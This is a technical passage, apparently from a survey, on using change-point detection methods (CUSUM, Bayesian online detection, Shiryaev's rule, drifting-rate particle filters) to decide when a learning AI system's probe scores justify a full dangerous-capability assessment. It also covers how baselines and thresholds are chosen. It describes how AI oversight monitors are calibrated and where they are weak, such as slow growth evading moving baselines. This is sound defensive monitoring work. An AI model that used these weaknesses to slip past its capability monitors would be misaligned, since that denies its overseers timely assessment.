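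The researchers ran the model on 100 cancer-free examinations a day and recorded its specificity, the share it correctly classified as free of cancer. After 60 days they applied a filter that removed noise from the images, and continued for another 60 days. The filter raised the average specificity from 0.837 to 0.876. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random selections of examinations, using a two-sided CUSUM with four combinations of the allowance k and threshold h, both in standard deviations of the daily score:

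| Threshold h | Allowance k | Average delay | Mean time to false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| 4 | 1 | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |
| 5 | 1 | 8.9 days | No false alarms |

The simulated delays are about a day shorter than theory predicts in every row, probably because the study counts an alarm on the first changed day as a delay of zero, while the theoretical figure counts it as one. With that adjustment, theory and simulation agree well.

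The false-alarm figures are less reliable. Each repetition had only 60 unchanged days, so the researchers divided the total number of days observed by the number of false alarms. That total was at most 60,000 days, so the figure of 14,979 days is based on four alarms. The paper also doesn't explain why its figure for h = 5 and k = 0.5, 990 days, is about twice the 465 days that textbook calculations give for normal scores with the same settings.

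Prathapan and colleagues also simulated smaller shifts, which show the effect of setting the allowance k for the wrong shift size. They lowered the mean of normally distributed scores from 0.86 to 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a shift of 0.6 standard deviations. With h = 4 and k = 0.6, the average delay was 26.5 days and the mean time to false alarm was 404 days. With k = 1, which is meant for shifts of two standard deviations, they were 184 and 8,197 days. The study didn't try k = 0.3, which would match the true shift. The approximation used above suggests that this setting would detect the shift in about 39 days, with false alarms as rare as with k = 1.

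The researchers then repeated the test with a small classifier whose performance fell by the same amount. The delays stayed within about 15% of those for normally distributed scores, but with h = 4 and k = 1 the mean time to false alarm dropped from 8,197 days to 1,038. Delay depends mostly on the average score after the change. False alarms depend on rare extreme scores, and the classifier's scores probably weren't close enough to a normal distribution in that range. An operator who uses a textbook threshold can therefore expect roughly the right delay but a badly wrong false-alarm rate.

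### Why no fixed threshold suits every stream

All these calculations assume a fixed threshold. In *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption for classifiers that have to adapt to changes in the data they predict, known as concept drift. An alarm in their setting triggers retraining, and they judge a threshold by the classifier's accuracy over the whole stream.

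The paper proves that no single threshold gives the best accuracy for every dataset, model and method of retraining. Even a perfect detector, with no delay and no false alarms, may fail to give the best accuracy, since retraining after a very slight change can make a classifier forget something useful. A third theorem states that the best sequence of changing thresholds does at least as well as the best fixed one. This is unsurprising, because a fixed threshold is a sequence that never changes. The paper presents the theorem as proof that changing thresholds are strictly better, but as stated it allows a tie. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the best sequence.

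One algorithm searches for a good alarm threshold by experiment. After each alarm, it briefly runs three versions of the classifier side by side: one retrained on the previous batch of data, one retrained on the current batch, and one left unchanged. If the version retrained on the previous batch is the most accurate, the alarm probably came late, and the algorithm lowers the threshold. If the unchanged version is the most accurate, the alarm was probably false, and the algorithm raises the threshold. On a dataset of airline flights, this reduced one detector's alarms from 36 to 3 and raised accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%. Most other combinations of detector and dataset also improved. With another detector, however, accuracy on the airline data fell from 55.6% to 52.2% when the classifier retrained only after alarms.

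The algorithm would be hard to adapt to capability probes. A classifier's accuracy shows within a few batches whether an alarm was useful, but a probe's operator needs a full assessment to find out, and a missed rise in a dangerous capability may produce no feedback at all. Raising the threshold after every false alarm would also delay detection of the next real change, and nothing would lower the threshold again.

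The operator can vary the threshold for reasons known in advance. A major update to the weights makes a change more likely, which justifies a lower threshold for the next few runs. The operator can offset the extra false alarms with a higher threshold between major updates, and can estimate the schedule's mean time to false alarm by simulating it on scores with no change point.

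## Bayesian online change-point detection: a probability for how long ago the change came

CUSUM reduces the whole history of scores to one number and gives no measure of uncertainty for its estimate of when a change began. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that keeps a probability for every possible date of the latest change and updates them all after each new score. An operator can use these probabilities to calculate how likely it is that the system has changed, and to estimate when it changed and its new pass rate. The operator has to specify in advance how often changes happen and what pass rates they might lead to, and the method does not automatically limit false alarms.

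### Run lengths and the hazard

In this method, the *run length* is the number of scores since the latest change. It differs from the "average run length" of control charts, which is the mean time to an alarm. If a system last changed 30 scores ago, its run length is 30. After the next score, the run length becomes 31, or 0 if the system changes between that score and the following one.

The prior probability of a drop to zero is the *hazard*, H. With H = 1/100, the operator expects one change per 100 runs on average. According to *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* (2019), a constant hazard means that the gaps between changes follow a geometric distribution. At H = 1/100, half of the gaps last 69 runs or fewer.

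### Updating the probabilities after each score

For every possible run length r, the operator calculates a predictive probability π_r(x_t), the chance of the new score x_t given only the r scores since the supposed change. Each run length then splits in two. It can grow by one:

P(r_t = r + 1) ∝ P(r_{t−1} = r) × π_r(x_t) × (1 − H)

or it can reset to zero, and the operator adds up the resets from all run lengths:

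P(r_t = 0) ∝ Σ_r P(r_{t−1} = r) × π_r(x_t) × H

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The operator divides each result by the sum of all the results so that the probabilities add up to 1, and is then ready for the next score.

For pass counts, a convenient source of predictive probabilities is the beta-binomial model. It describes the operator's belief about the pass rate by a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose mean is a/(a + b). A run with x passes in 50 turns this into Beta(a + x, b + 50 − x), so updating takes two additions. The predictive probability of x passes is

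π(x) = C(50, x) × B(a + x, b + 50 − x) / B(a, b)

where C(50, x) is the number of ways to choose x tasks from 50, and B is the beta function, which most statistical software provides. Each run length has its own a and b. A run length of zero has no scores yet, so it uses the operator's prior for a new pass rate. The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all pass rates as equally likely and gives every score from 0 to 50 the same probability, 1/51. Like the simplest version of the running example, this model treats the 50 attempts as independent and equally hard.

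### A worked example

Suppose the operator has 30 baseline runs with 300 passes in 1,500 attempts. Updating the flat prior with these results gives a Beta(301, 1201) distribution for the baseline pass rate. With a hazard of 1/100, the run length before the next score is 30 with probability 99% and 0 with probability 1%.

The next five runs bring 10, 9, 11, 16 and 17 passes. The first three scores change almost nothing. The 16 passes on run 4 are about as probable under the baseline (1.7%) as under a completely unknown pass rate (2.0%), so they hardly count as evidence either way. The calculation for the 17 passes on run 5 is:

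| Run length before the score | Probability | Chance of 17 passes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 (no change since the baseline) | 97.2% | 1.0% | 0.00996 |
| 2 to 4 (change at run 1, 2 or 3) | 0.7% | 5.5% | 0.00040 |
| 1 (change at run 4) | 1.1% | 8.3% | 0.00093 |
| 0 (change at run 5) | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.00020 |

The products add up to 0.01148. The probability that the baseline still holds is now 0.99 × 0.00996/0.01148, or 86%, and the probability of a change at run 4 is 8%. A score of 17 is eight times as probable if the system changed at run 4, because the pass rate estimated from the 16 passes is already about a third.

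Five scores are not enough to overcome the low prior probability of a change. If the next three runs bring 15, 16 and 17 passes, the belief moves to a short run length:

| Run | Passes | No change since the baseline | Latest change at run 4 | Latest change at another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 98.7% | – | 0.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 97.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 17 | 85.9% | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 15 | 71.8% | 16.1% | 11.1% |
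| 7 | 16 | 38.1% | 36.9% | 24.0% |
| 8 | 17 | 8.4% | 57.1% | 33.5% |

The remaining 1% in each row is the probability that the run length has just dropped to zero. By run 8, the most likely run length is 5 instead of 38.

Without the baseline runs, the probability of no change would still be above 95% after the first five scores, because three scores of about 10 don't establish the old pass rate well enough to make 16 and 17 look unusual.

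For comparison, the earlier CUSUM with a threshold of 5.9 raises its alarm on run 7. It has the advantage of being given both pass rates beforehand, while the Bayesian method here estimates the old rate from data and is given no information about the new one.

### A date and a level, with their uncertainty

After run 8, there is an 85% chance that the latest change came at run 3, 4 or 5, so the updates just before those runs are the ones to examine first. If the change came at run 4, the new pass rate has a Beta(82, 170) distribution, with a mean of 32.5% and a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 38%. CUSUM gives only a single estimate of when the change came and a rough average of the scores since then.

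These probabilities are only as reliable as the model used to compute them. Effects shared by a whole run make scores vary more than the beta-binomial model allows, so the method would infer changes too readily. A model that assumes abrupt steps also fits gradual growth badly.

Adams and MacKay tested the method on measurements from a drilled well, Dow Jones returns and the dates of coal-mining disasters. They compared the results with visible shifts and known historical events, but did not measure false alarms or detection delays. According to *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023), later researchers seldom derived theoretical limits on either.

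### Turning the probabilities into an alarm

With a constant hazard H, an alarm can't be based on the probability that the run length is zero. The reset term is always H times the total, so that probability is 1% whatever the scores are. The operator has to look at short run lengths instead.

One option is to watch the most likely run length, which *Bayesian Autoregressive Online Change-Point Detection with Time-Varying Parameters* (2024) uses to divide a series into regimes. In the example, this is still 37 after run 7 and drops to 5 only on run 8. Another option is to raise an alarm when the probability of any single short run length passes a threshold. But Wendelberger, Gray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* that uncertainty about the exact date splits the probability among neighbouring dates,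 so none may reach the threshold. In the example, a change is over 90% probable after run 8, but no single date has more than 57%. Wendelberger and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities in a window of neighbouring run lengths. For a probe set, the operator could use a window such as run lengths 1 to 30.

A single odd score can still cause a false alarm. If the first run after the baseline has 24 passes, the probability of a change jumps to about 95%. If the next run scores 10, the probability that the baseline still holds rises back to about 83%. Waiting for a second run before raising an alarm would therefore prevent many such mistakes, but it would delay the alarm by one day.

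Wendelberger and colleagues use a more elaborate remedy. When their method finds a possible change, it calculates the probability that a recent observation is an outlier from a separate distribution, and removes that observation if the probability exceeds 90%. They simulated series of 270 observations, each with one real change and one outlier. The ordinary method made 0.9 to 1.0 false detections per series, while the version with the outlier check made 0.02 to 0.32, with about the same detection delay. On satellite data from 114 places in Myanmar, the check reduced false detections from 0.65 to 0.32 per place, but also reduced the share of real deforestation detected from 95% to 87%.

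### Setting the threshold by simulation

An alarm threshold of 95% does not limit false alarms to any particular rate. The posterior probability is correct on average only if changes occur as often as the hazard implies and the new pass rates follow the prior. CUSUM's threshold, by contrast, guarantees a minimum mean time to false alarm without assuming anything about when changes happen.

The operator can get a similar assurance by simulating scores from an unchanged system, using each task's own pass rate and a realistic run effect, and adjusting the threshold until the average time to a false alarm is, say, 365 runs. The standard deviation of these times is usually about as large as their mean, so it takes around 400 simulated alarms to estimate the mean to within about 5%.

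Some researchers have modified the method to allow a mathematical guarantee. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay* (2020) analyses a version for pass/fail data, and Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023) extend it to data with more than two categories in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*. The algorithm gives each possible starting point a weight based on how well the data since then predict each new observation. It declares a change and discards all earlier data as soon as a later starting point has more weight than the oldest one.

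A parameter η controls how much weight a new starting point receives. Alami and colleagues prove that if η is small enough, the chance of any false alarm before the change stays below a chosen limit. If η is also large enough, the detection delay has an upper bound. As the permitted chance of a false alarm becomes very small, this bound grows at the same rate as the best possible delay.

Their practical advice is to set η to about 1/n, where n is the number of observations since the last restart. They state that this meets both conditions, but it doesn't meet the first. For 100 pass/fail observations and a 5% limit on false alarms, their formula requires η to be below one in a million, whereas 1/n is one in 100. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so 1/n may still work well in practice, but an operator who uses it should check the false-alarm rate by simulation.

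### Shiryaev's rule

Albert Shiryaev solved a simpler version of the problem in the early 1960s. His rule assumes that the operator knows the score distributions before and after the change, and that only one change will occur. It therefore needs only one probability, p_t, that the change has already happened. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the update in two steps. The first allows for a change since the last run, and the second takes the new score into account:

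p̃ = p_{t−1} + (1 − p_{t−1}) × H

p_t = p̃Λ_t / (p̃Λ_t + 1 − p̃)

Here Λ_t is the likelihood ratio of the new score, without the logarithm that CUSUM uses. In the worked example, with known rates of 20% and 30% and H = 1/100, the probability of a change is 10% after run 4, 60% after run 5, 86% after run 6 and 98% after run 7. The general method reached only 13% after run 5, mostly because it is not given the new pass rate.

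If the operator raises an alarm when p_t reaches 95%, the probability that the alarm comes before the change is at most 5%. Halme and Koivunen prove this by noting that whenever the rule stops, the probability that no change has happened is at most 5%, so the average over all possible stopping points is too. Shiryaev proved that, with a constant hazard and independent scores, a rule of this form has the shortest average delay for its false-alarm probability. Polunchenko and colleagues add that the rule is strictly optimal only if its threshold gives exactly the permitted false-alarm probability, which is rarely possible.

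The guarantee holds on average over change times drawn from the operator's prior. If real changes are much rarer than the hazard implies, the system stays unchanged for longer and the detector has more chances to raise a false alarm. The guarantee also does not apply to a system that never changes.

Halme and Koivunen compared the rules in a simulation with a shift of half a standard deviation, with every threshold set to give a mean time to false alarm of 1,000 observations. CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, which was for a change at the very start of monitoring. Shiryaev's rule detected later changes faster than CUSUM, whether its hazard was 1/50 or 1/1,000. As the hazard approaches zero, the odds of a change divided by the hazard become the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, so Shiryaev–Roberts is in effect Shiryaev's rule for an operator who has no idea when to expect a change.

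### How much the hazard and the prior matter

The hazard strongly affects the probabilities. After run 8 in the worked example, lowering the hazard from 1/100 to 1/1,000 raises the probability that no change has occurred from 8% to about 49%. The hazard has little effect on when the alarms come if the operator recalibrates the threshold by simulation. The odds of a change are roughly proportional to the hazard, so a tenfold lower hazard leads to a correspondingly lower threshold.

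The prior for the new pass rate also matters. The flat prior puts much of its probability on implausible jumps, such as a rise from 20% to 90%. Replacing it with Beta(6, 14), which has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points, lowers the probability of no change after run 7 from 38% to 15%. An operator can base the prior on how much earlier updates moved the score. Wendelberger and colleagues did something similar with historical satellite data.

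General benchmarks suggest roughly how much poor settings can reduce accuracy. *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (2020) compared the results of several methods with human annotations of real series. The Bayesian method averaged between 0.46 and 0.66 on the study's measures with default settings, and between 0.78 and 0.94 with the best settings for each series. Nobody could achieve the higher scores in practice, because choosing those settings required knowing the right answers. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026) uses the same two kinds of test on software performance data and likewise treats the best-tuned results as an upper bound.

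### Raising the hazard at known updates

The operator can raise the hazard for the first run after a major update instead of lowering the alarm threshold. The recursion works just as well if H differs from run to run, so the hazard can stay low at other times. *Asymptotic Bayesian Theory of Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models* (2016) analyses Shiryaev's rule with general priors of this kind, which need not be geometric.

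Suppose the developer released a major update between runs 3 and 4, and the operator set the hazard for that step to 1/10 instead of 1/100. The probability of no change would then be 47% instead of 86% after run 5, and 8% instead of 38% after run 7. With the constant hazard, the probability would not fall to that level until after run 8.

If the update had no effect, the added probability of a change falls quickly. For example, if the first run after the update scores 10, the probability that the update changed the pass rate falls from 10% to less than 2%. The simulation used to set the threshold should use the same hazard schedule.

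The hazard between updates should be low but above zero, because a learning system's stored memory can change then. If an operator sets the hazard to zero, the method will never detect a change that occurs between updates, however strong the evidence.

### Growing computation and Bagel

Each run of the probe set adds another possible run length, so the work per run grows steadily and the total work grows with the square of the number of runs. *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget* (2022) notes that the number of stored probabilities grows too. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely run lengths once their total probability is below a small threshold, such as 1 in 10,000. As with Lorden's search, this pruning is necessary for a fast data stream but not for a daily probe set.

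Discarding run lengths, known as pruning, can also remove the correct one. *Bagel* (Yang, Fearnhead and Grose, 2026) shows a simulated series in which a pruning method kept only the 50 most likely change dates. Some of the dates it had discarded by step 1,600 would have been among the most likely by step 2,000.

Bagel, published in November 2026, instead merges pairs of neighbouring dates that imply nearly the same values after the change, and from then on updates each pair as one. For each possible merger, it multiplies the probability of the date whose estimate would be discarded by the difference between the two estimates, and it always chooses the merger for which this product is smallest. It keeps every date, so the operator can still recover a probability for each one.

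Bagel considers at most one change at a time. This lets the data after a change depend on what came before, so Bagel can also model a change of slope or a shift in a daily rhythm. The alarm depends on the Bayes factor, which measures how much better a change explains the data than no change does. Yang and colleagues keep the prior probability of a change constant over time and set the threshold by simulation. A different constant would change the threshold but not the alarms.

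They tested the method on 500 simulated series of 2,000 observations with a change at 1,000, and calibrated the thresholds for a 5% chance of a false alarm over an unchanged series. With 500 series, that calibration is accurate to about two percentage points either way. The results for a change in the mean, when the noise level was unknown and the faster methods kept 50 candidates, were:

| Method | Average delay | False or missing alarms | Error in the 95% set of dates |
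|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 282 observations | 4% | 0.02 points |
| Bagel | 282 observations | 4% | 0.27 points |
| Pruning | 306 observations | 8% | 57 points |

The last column shows how much probability the exact calculation gives to the dates in each method's "95%" set, for comparison with 95%. Pruning raised its alarms only slightly later but was badly overconfident about when the change had happened. An operator who used it to find the responsible update could easily examine the wrong updates.

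Yang and colleagues also applied Bagel to a week of traffic from language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The data were the average number of tokens generated per coding request in each five-minute interval, so this tested Bagel on workload, not capability scores. They used the first day, a Friday, as the baseline and set the threshold for a 10% chance of a false alarm over the other six days.

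Bagel raised three alarms and dated the changes to Saturday, Sunday and Monday mornings. It detected the first after 35 minutes and the third after 100 minutes. The second, mainly a change in the daily rhythm, took about 23 hours. There were no labels to check these dates against, but they match visible shifts in the data. The model included a daily cycle but no weekly one, and its only baseline day was a weekday, so Bagel probably detected the start and end of the weekend.

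## Choosing a baseline for a system that is expected to improve

The methods described so far compare new scores with a period when the system was stable. A learning system may never have such a period, because its developer keeps updating it to make it better. The hypothesis that nothing has changed becomes false at the first effective update, and with enough data a sensitive test will reject it however small the gain. The operator has to decide how large a change justifies a full assessment and what starting point to measure it from.

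### Any change, or too much change

Some tests aim to detect any change at all. People who use a model through a provider's servers can't see whether the provider has altered it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap method, B3IT, for finding out.

For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely first token, so the first token varies even at temperature zero. Chauvin and colleagues call these prompts border inputs. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, and the model then always produces the same token.

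B3IT finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that give more than one first token. It then samples up to five of these prompts 50 times each to build a reference. Each later check takes three samples per prompt and compares the token frequencies with the reference. When two tokens are equally likely, three samples miss one of them a quarter of the time, so a single prompt would be unreliable.

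In tests on nine small open-weight models, B3IT gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, and 87% of the time even when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. The researchers also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) and found them on about three-quarters. They monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list once a day for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirms one of these, in which the provider Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

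In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin considers small changes acceptable if providers disclose them, and says one reason to monitor is to check whether earlier audits still apply. For a model like Cursor's Composer, which gets a new checkpoint every few hours, B3IT would probably raise a correct alarm at almost every update. An operator couldn't use these alarms to decide when to run a full assessment, because they contain no information about capability. But they could help an outside evaluator who doesn't know when updates happen, for example in deciding when to raise the hazard in a Bayesian detector.

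The alternative is to test whether the capability has changed by more than a tolerated amount. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives the example of a model with a target accuracy of 95% and a tolerated deviation of one point. Bastian, Kutta and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes*, write the hypothesis of acceptable change as

|μ_n − μ_1| ≤ Δ for every n,

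where μ_1 is the mean during a stable training period, μ_n is the mean at observation n, and Δ is the tolerance. An operator interested only in gains would drop the absolute value.

Bastian and colleagues illustrate the difference with 50 hours of blood glucose readings from a volunteer with type 1 diabetes. Glucose rises and falls with every meal, and the volunteer's insulin pump kept it from staying at dangerous levels for long. Four standard change-point methods, trained on about eight hours of overnight readings, all raised an alarm before any reading had left the normal range of 4 to 12 mmol/L. They were correct that the mean had changed, but the alarms were useless. The new method, with a tolerance of 4 mmol/L, raised no alarms. These results come from only one person's data.

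A tolerance makes the false-alarm rate harder to control. Noise has many chances to push the statistic over the threshold if the mean settles just inside the limit, but hardly any if the mean is far inside it. The operator can't know in advance which will happen, so Bastian and colleagues assume the worst about the future and relax that assumption as data arrive.

### Four baselines under steady growth

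Suppose the 50-task system passes 20% of its tasks at the last full assessment and then improves by 0.2 points a day, which is one more pass per run every ten days. When an alarm comes, if it comes at all, depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | What an alarm indicates | Result under steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| Level at the last full assessment (20%) | A large total gain since the assessment | Alarm around day 39, near 28% |
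| Tolerated ceiling (25%) | A pass rate above the accepted level | Alarm around day 59, near 32% |
| Average of the previous 20 runs | An unusually fast recent gain | Alarms only by chance |
| Forecast growth of 0.2 points a day | Growth faster than the forecast | Alarms only by chance |

If the baseline is the level at the last assessment, the CUSUM for a rise to 30% adds up passes in excess of 12.4 per run. The average score reaches 12.4 on day 24. After s more days, the accumulated excess is about 0.05s² passes, which reaches the alarm level of 10.9 when s is about 15. The alarm therefore comes around day 39, when the pass rate is about 28%. Noise, which this calculation ignores, tends to bring the alarm forward by several days. If growth continued at this rate, an operator who reassessed the system at every alarm and reset the baseline to the new level would need a full assessment every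 five or six weeks.

An operator who accepts any pass rate up to 25% can use that ceiling as the baseline. The CUSUM for a rise from 25% to 30% adds up each run's passes in excess of 13.7 and raises an alarm when the total reaches 23.5. It is guaranteed to run for an average of at least 365 runs before a false alarm at any constant pass rate up to 25%, because a lower pass rate makes high scores rarer. The CUSUM with a 20% baseline has no such guarantee, and would raise an alarm after about 40 runs on average if the system stayed at 24%. However, using the ceiling as the baseline slows detection. A sudden jump to 30% takes about 18 runs to detect instead of 4, and steady growth takes the pass rate to nearly 32% before the alarm. The ceiling should therefore be well below a dangerous level.

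A moving window compares each score with the average of the previous 20. Those scores are 10.5 days old on average, so the baseline lags about 2.1 points behind the system's current pass rate. The noise in a single score is 5.7 points, and the CUSUM does not respond to average gains of less than about 5 points, so the lag alone will never cause an alarm. By day 100 the pass rate has doubled to 40%, but the lag is still 2.1 points.

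The moving window does detect sudden jumps. A 10-point jump creates a 10-point gap that shrinks by half a point a day as new scores enter the window, and the CUSUM typically reaches its threshold on about the sixth run. After 20 days the window contains only scores from after the jump and the gap is gone, so the CUSUM has to raise an alarm before then.

A forecast trend removes the lag by predicting how much the system should have improved by each day. It detects acceleration, but a system that reaches a dangerous level at the predicted rate raises no alarm. The forecast also needs a lot of data. A straight line fitted to 30 daily scores gives the growth rate with a standard error of 0.12 points a day, more than half the growth rate in this example. Sixty days after the last fitted score, the forecast is typically off by about 9 points. Fitting 90 daily scores reduces that 60-day error to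 about 2.5 points.

The rate of improvement can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares several curves on four measures of progress across AI models, and reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of them relative to a single straight line fitted from 2023 onward. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration on one of these, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to April 2024, with growth 90% faster afterwards. These analyses are retrospective and cover many models, so they don't show how soon a test on one learning system would detect such a change.

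A system that learns through memory may not follow any trend. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) set out to measure whether agents that revise their own prompts, memory and skills make lasting gains or suffer growing interference between old and new lessons, which was unknown at the time.

The best baseline for triggering full assessments is either the level at the last assessment or a tolerated ceiling, because tests against either one respond to the total gain. Adding a moving-window baseline helps link a sudden jump to a particular update.

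### Fixed and moving limits on agents with memory

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) compared fixed and moving baselines on simulated groups of agents. In the main set-up, five agents using the older model GPT-4o mini answered 50 questions from their stored memories and exchanged answers. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed from time to time, so the agents had to keep updating their memories. When they didn't replace old answers, their accuracy on those ten questions soon fell to about 20%, no better than chance.

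Helm and colleagues summarised all the agents' answers at each step as a single number and placed control limits around its average. Limits fixed after an initial period produced repeated false alarms as the agents kept learning. With limits recalculated from the previous 200 steps, the number mostly stayed within them. They also found that moving limits can miss harmful change if it is slow enough.

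The experiment monitored shifts in the agents' answers rather than their capability, and the memories held simple facts. The result for fixed limits still applies to capability probes, but an alarm caused by ordinary learning is not always false. It is false if the operator is looking for misbehaviour. If the operator is looking for new dangerous capabilities, an alarm after a large enough gain is correct, because ordinary learning can produce them.

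### The probability that a drifting pass rate is still acceptable

The Bayesian detector described earlier assumes that the pass rate stays constant between sudden changes. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (Ross, 2026) instead models a rate that can move a little at every step, and calculates the probability that the rate is currently within an acceptable range. This suits a learning system whose pass rate is allowed to rise up to a limit, because the method doesn't have to treat gradual improvement as a series of separate changes.

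If θ_t is the pass rate on run t, the model for a probe set would be

ln(θ_t / (1 − θ_t)) = ln(θ_{t−1} / (1 − θ_{t−1})) + ε_t,

where ε_t is a normally distributed random step with mean zero. The logarithm of the odds keeps the pass rate between 0% and 100%. The number of passes then follows a binomial distribution with rate θ_t.

No simple formula gives the resulting probabilities, so Ross uses a particle filter. The filter keeps thousands of possible values of the current rate, called particles. It moves each one by a random step, then weights it by how well it predicts the new score. The share of the total weight on particles at or below the ceiling is the estimated probability that the rate is still acceptable, and the filter raises an alarm when this probability drops below a threshold.

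Ross tested the method on a simulated factory that inspects 500 items per batch and tolerates a defect rate of up to 2%. The true rate stayed at 1% for 50 batches and then rose by 0.05 points per batch, passing 2% at batch 71. The results depended heavily on the alarm threshold:

| Alarm when the probability of an acceptable rate is below | Average delay after passing 2% | Average number of earlier alarms |
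|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 0.03 batches | 1.59 |
| 50% | 2.9 batches | 0.26 |
| 10% | 9.0 batches | 0.006 |

Ross chose the 98.5% threshold by simulation, aiming for about one false alarm in 200 batches when the rate stays at its starting level. At that threshold, the alarm had often gone off already while the rate was still rising towards 2%, so the almost immediate detection is less impressive than it looks. Such an early warning may be welcome for a dangerous capability, but the 50% threshold looks like a better compromise if full assessments are expensive.

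A 50-task probe set provides a tenth as many trials per run as Ross's factory, so the delays could be much longer. With Ross's setting for the size of the random step, a pass rate near 20% would typically move by about 1.3 points a day, several times the growth in the running example, so the filter would give too much weight to the latest score. An operator could estimate a more realistic step from past updates and add a constant to the equation if steady improvement is likely.

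### Errors from a short baseline

The calculations so far treat the baseline as known, but an operator has to estimate it from a limited number of runs. With 30 runs of 50 equally hard tasks, the standard error of the average is about one percentage point. If the estimate is one point too low, the CUSUM subtracts 11.9 passes per run instead of 12.4, and the mean time to false alarm falls to roughly a third of its intended value. If the estimate is one point too high, detecting a rise to 30% takes about a quarter longer. The error doesn't average out, because every later score is compared with the same wrong number.

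Gandy and Kvaløy simulated CUSUM charts designed to run for an average of 100 observations before a false alarm (*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, 2011). When they estimated the baseline from 50 observations, more than 20% of the charts averaged fewer than 50 observations before a false alarm. The effect was still substantial with 1,000 baseline observations.

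If the threshold is set so that the mean time to false alarm is right on average across all possible baselines, some charts will still give false alarms too often. A few charts with baselines that are too high run for a very long time without a false alarm, which raises the average and hides the charts that perform badly. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) recommends stating how often a chart with an estimated baseline will meet its minimum mean time to false alarm.

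Gandy and Kvaløy use the bootstrap to correct a threshold that may be too low. The operator generates many artificial baseline samples that resemble the real one and calculates the threshold each would suggest. Comparing these thresholds with the ones actually needed shows how much too low a threshold is likely to be, and the operator raises the real threshold accordingly. In the simulations, about 90% of the adjusted charts reached the intended mean of 100, as planned, and detection was only slightly slower.

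More baseline data would also help, but a learning system may change while the operator collects them. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 baseline samples for a firm false-alarm guarantee with its own type of CUSUM. At one run a day, 100 samples would take more than three months, and the system in the growth example would gain 20 points in that time. Even a 30-day baseline would be about 3 points too low by the time monitoring began.

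The operator can avoid this by saving a copy of the system at the full assessment, with its weights and memory frozen, and running the probe set on that copy many times. A hundred runs reduce the sampling error in the average to about 0.6 points. It is better to spread the runs over several weeks, while the live system continues to learn, because the operator can't measure how much scores vary between days from runs done in a single day.

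Ross's simulations show that a very short baseline can badly impair a Bayesian detector. In a test on the times between failures, when the prior for the baseline was inaccurate, the average delay in detecting the first change was 7.2 observations with 50 baseline observations and 17.2 with only five. With an extremely vague prior and five baseline observations, the detector missed the first change in 19% of series.

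### Charts that estimate their own baseline

A self-starting CUSUM needs no separate baseline period. It compares each new score with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier scores (Lombard and Hawkins, 2019, *CUSUM Average Run Length*). It then adjusts the result for the uncertainty in those estimates, which is greatest at the start. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the adjusted values behave exactly as if the baseline were known, so the usual thresholds apply. The chart can start after as few as three scores.

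Lombard and Hawkins wrote their paper to answer critics who had pointed out that the false-alarm rate still depends on the first few scores. They reply that an operator who collects fresh warm-up scores after every alarm will see the intended rate on average over many restarts. This is correct, but a probe set with one alarm a year won't have many restarts, so its operator has good reason to care about the particular warm-up scores the chart is using.

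Growth is a bigger difficulty because the running mean rises with the system, as in the Page–Hinkley test, although more slowly than a 20-day average. In the growth example, a CUSUM that uses this mean, with the same allowance and threshold as before, would raise its alarm around day 69, when the pass rate is about 34%. A self-starting chart is therefore better for detecting jumps in a fairly stable system than for measuring slow improvement.

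### When to reset the baseline

AI Stupid Level relearns its baseline after every alarm, which makes sense for a website that reports changes to users. An operator watching for dangerous capabilities shouldn't do the same, because a higher capability level would become the baseline before anyone had assessed it. Ross similarly keeps the reference fixed during monitoring so that new observations can't change what counts as acceptable.

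The operator should change the baseline only after a full assessment. If the assessment shows that the capability hasn't risen, the operator can keep the old baseline, although a second false alarm soon afterwards would suggest that it is too low. If the capability has risen to a level that the operator accepts, the detector needs a new baseline from that version of the system. The threshold may also need to change, because the noise depends on the pass rate. Xie notes that a detected change can invalidate earlier calibration.

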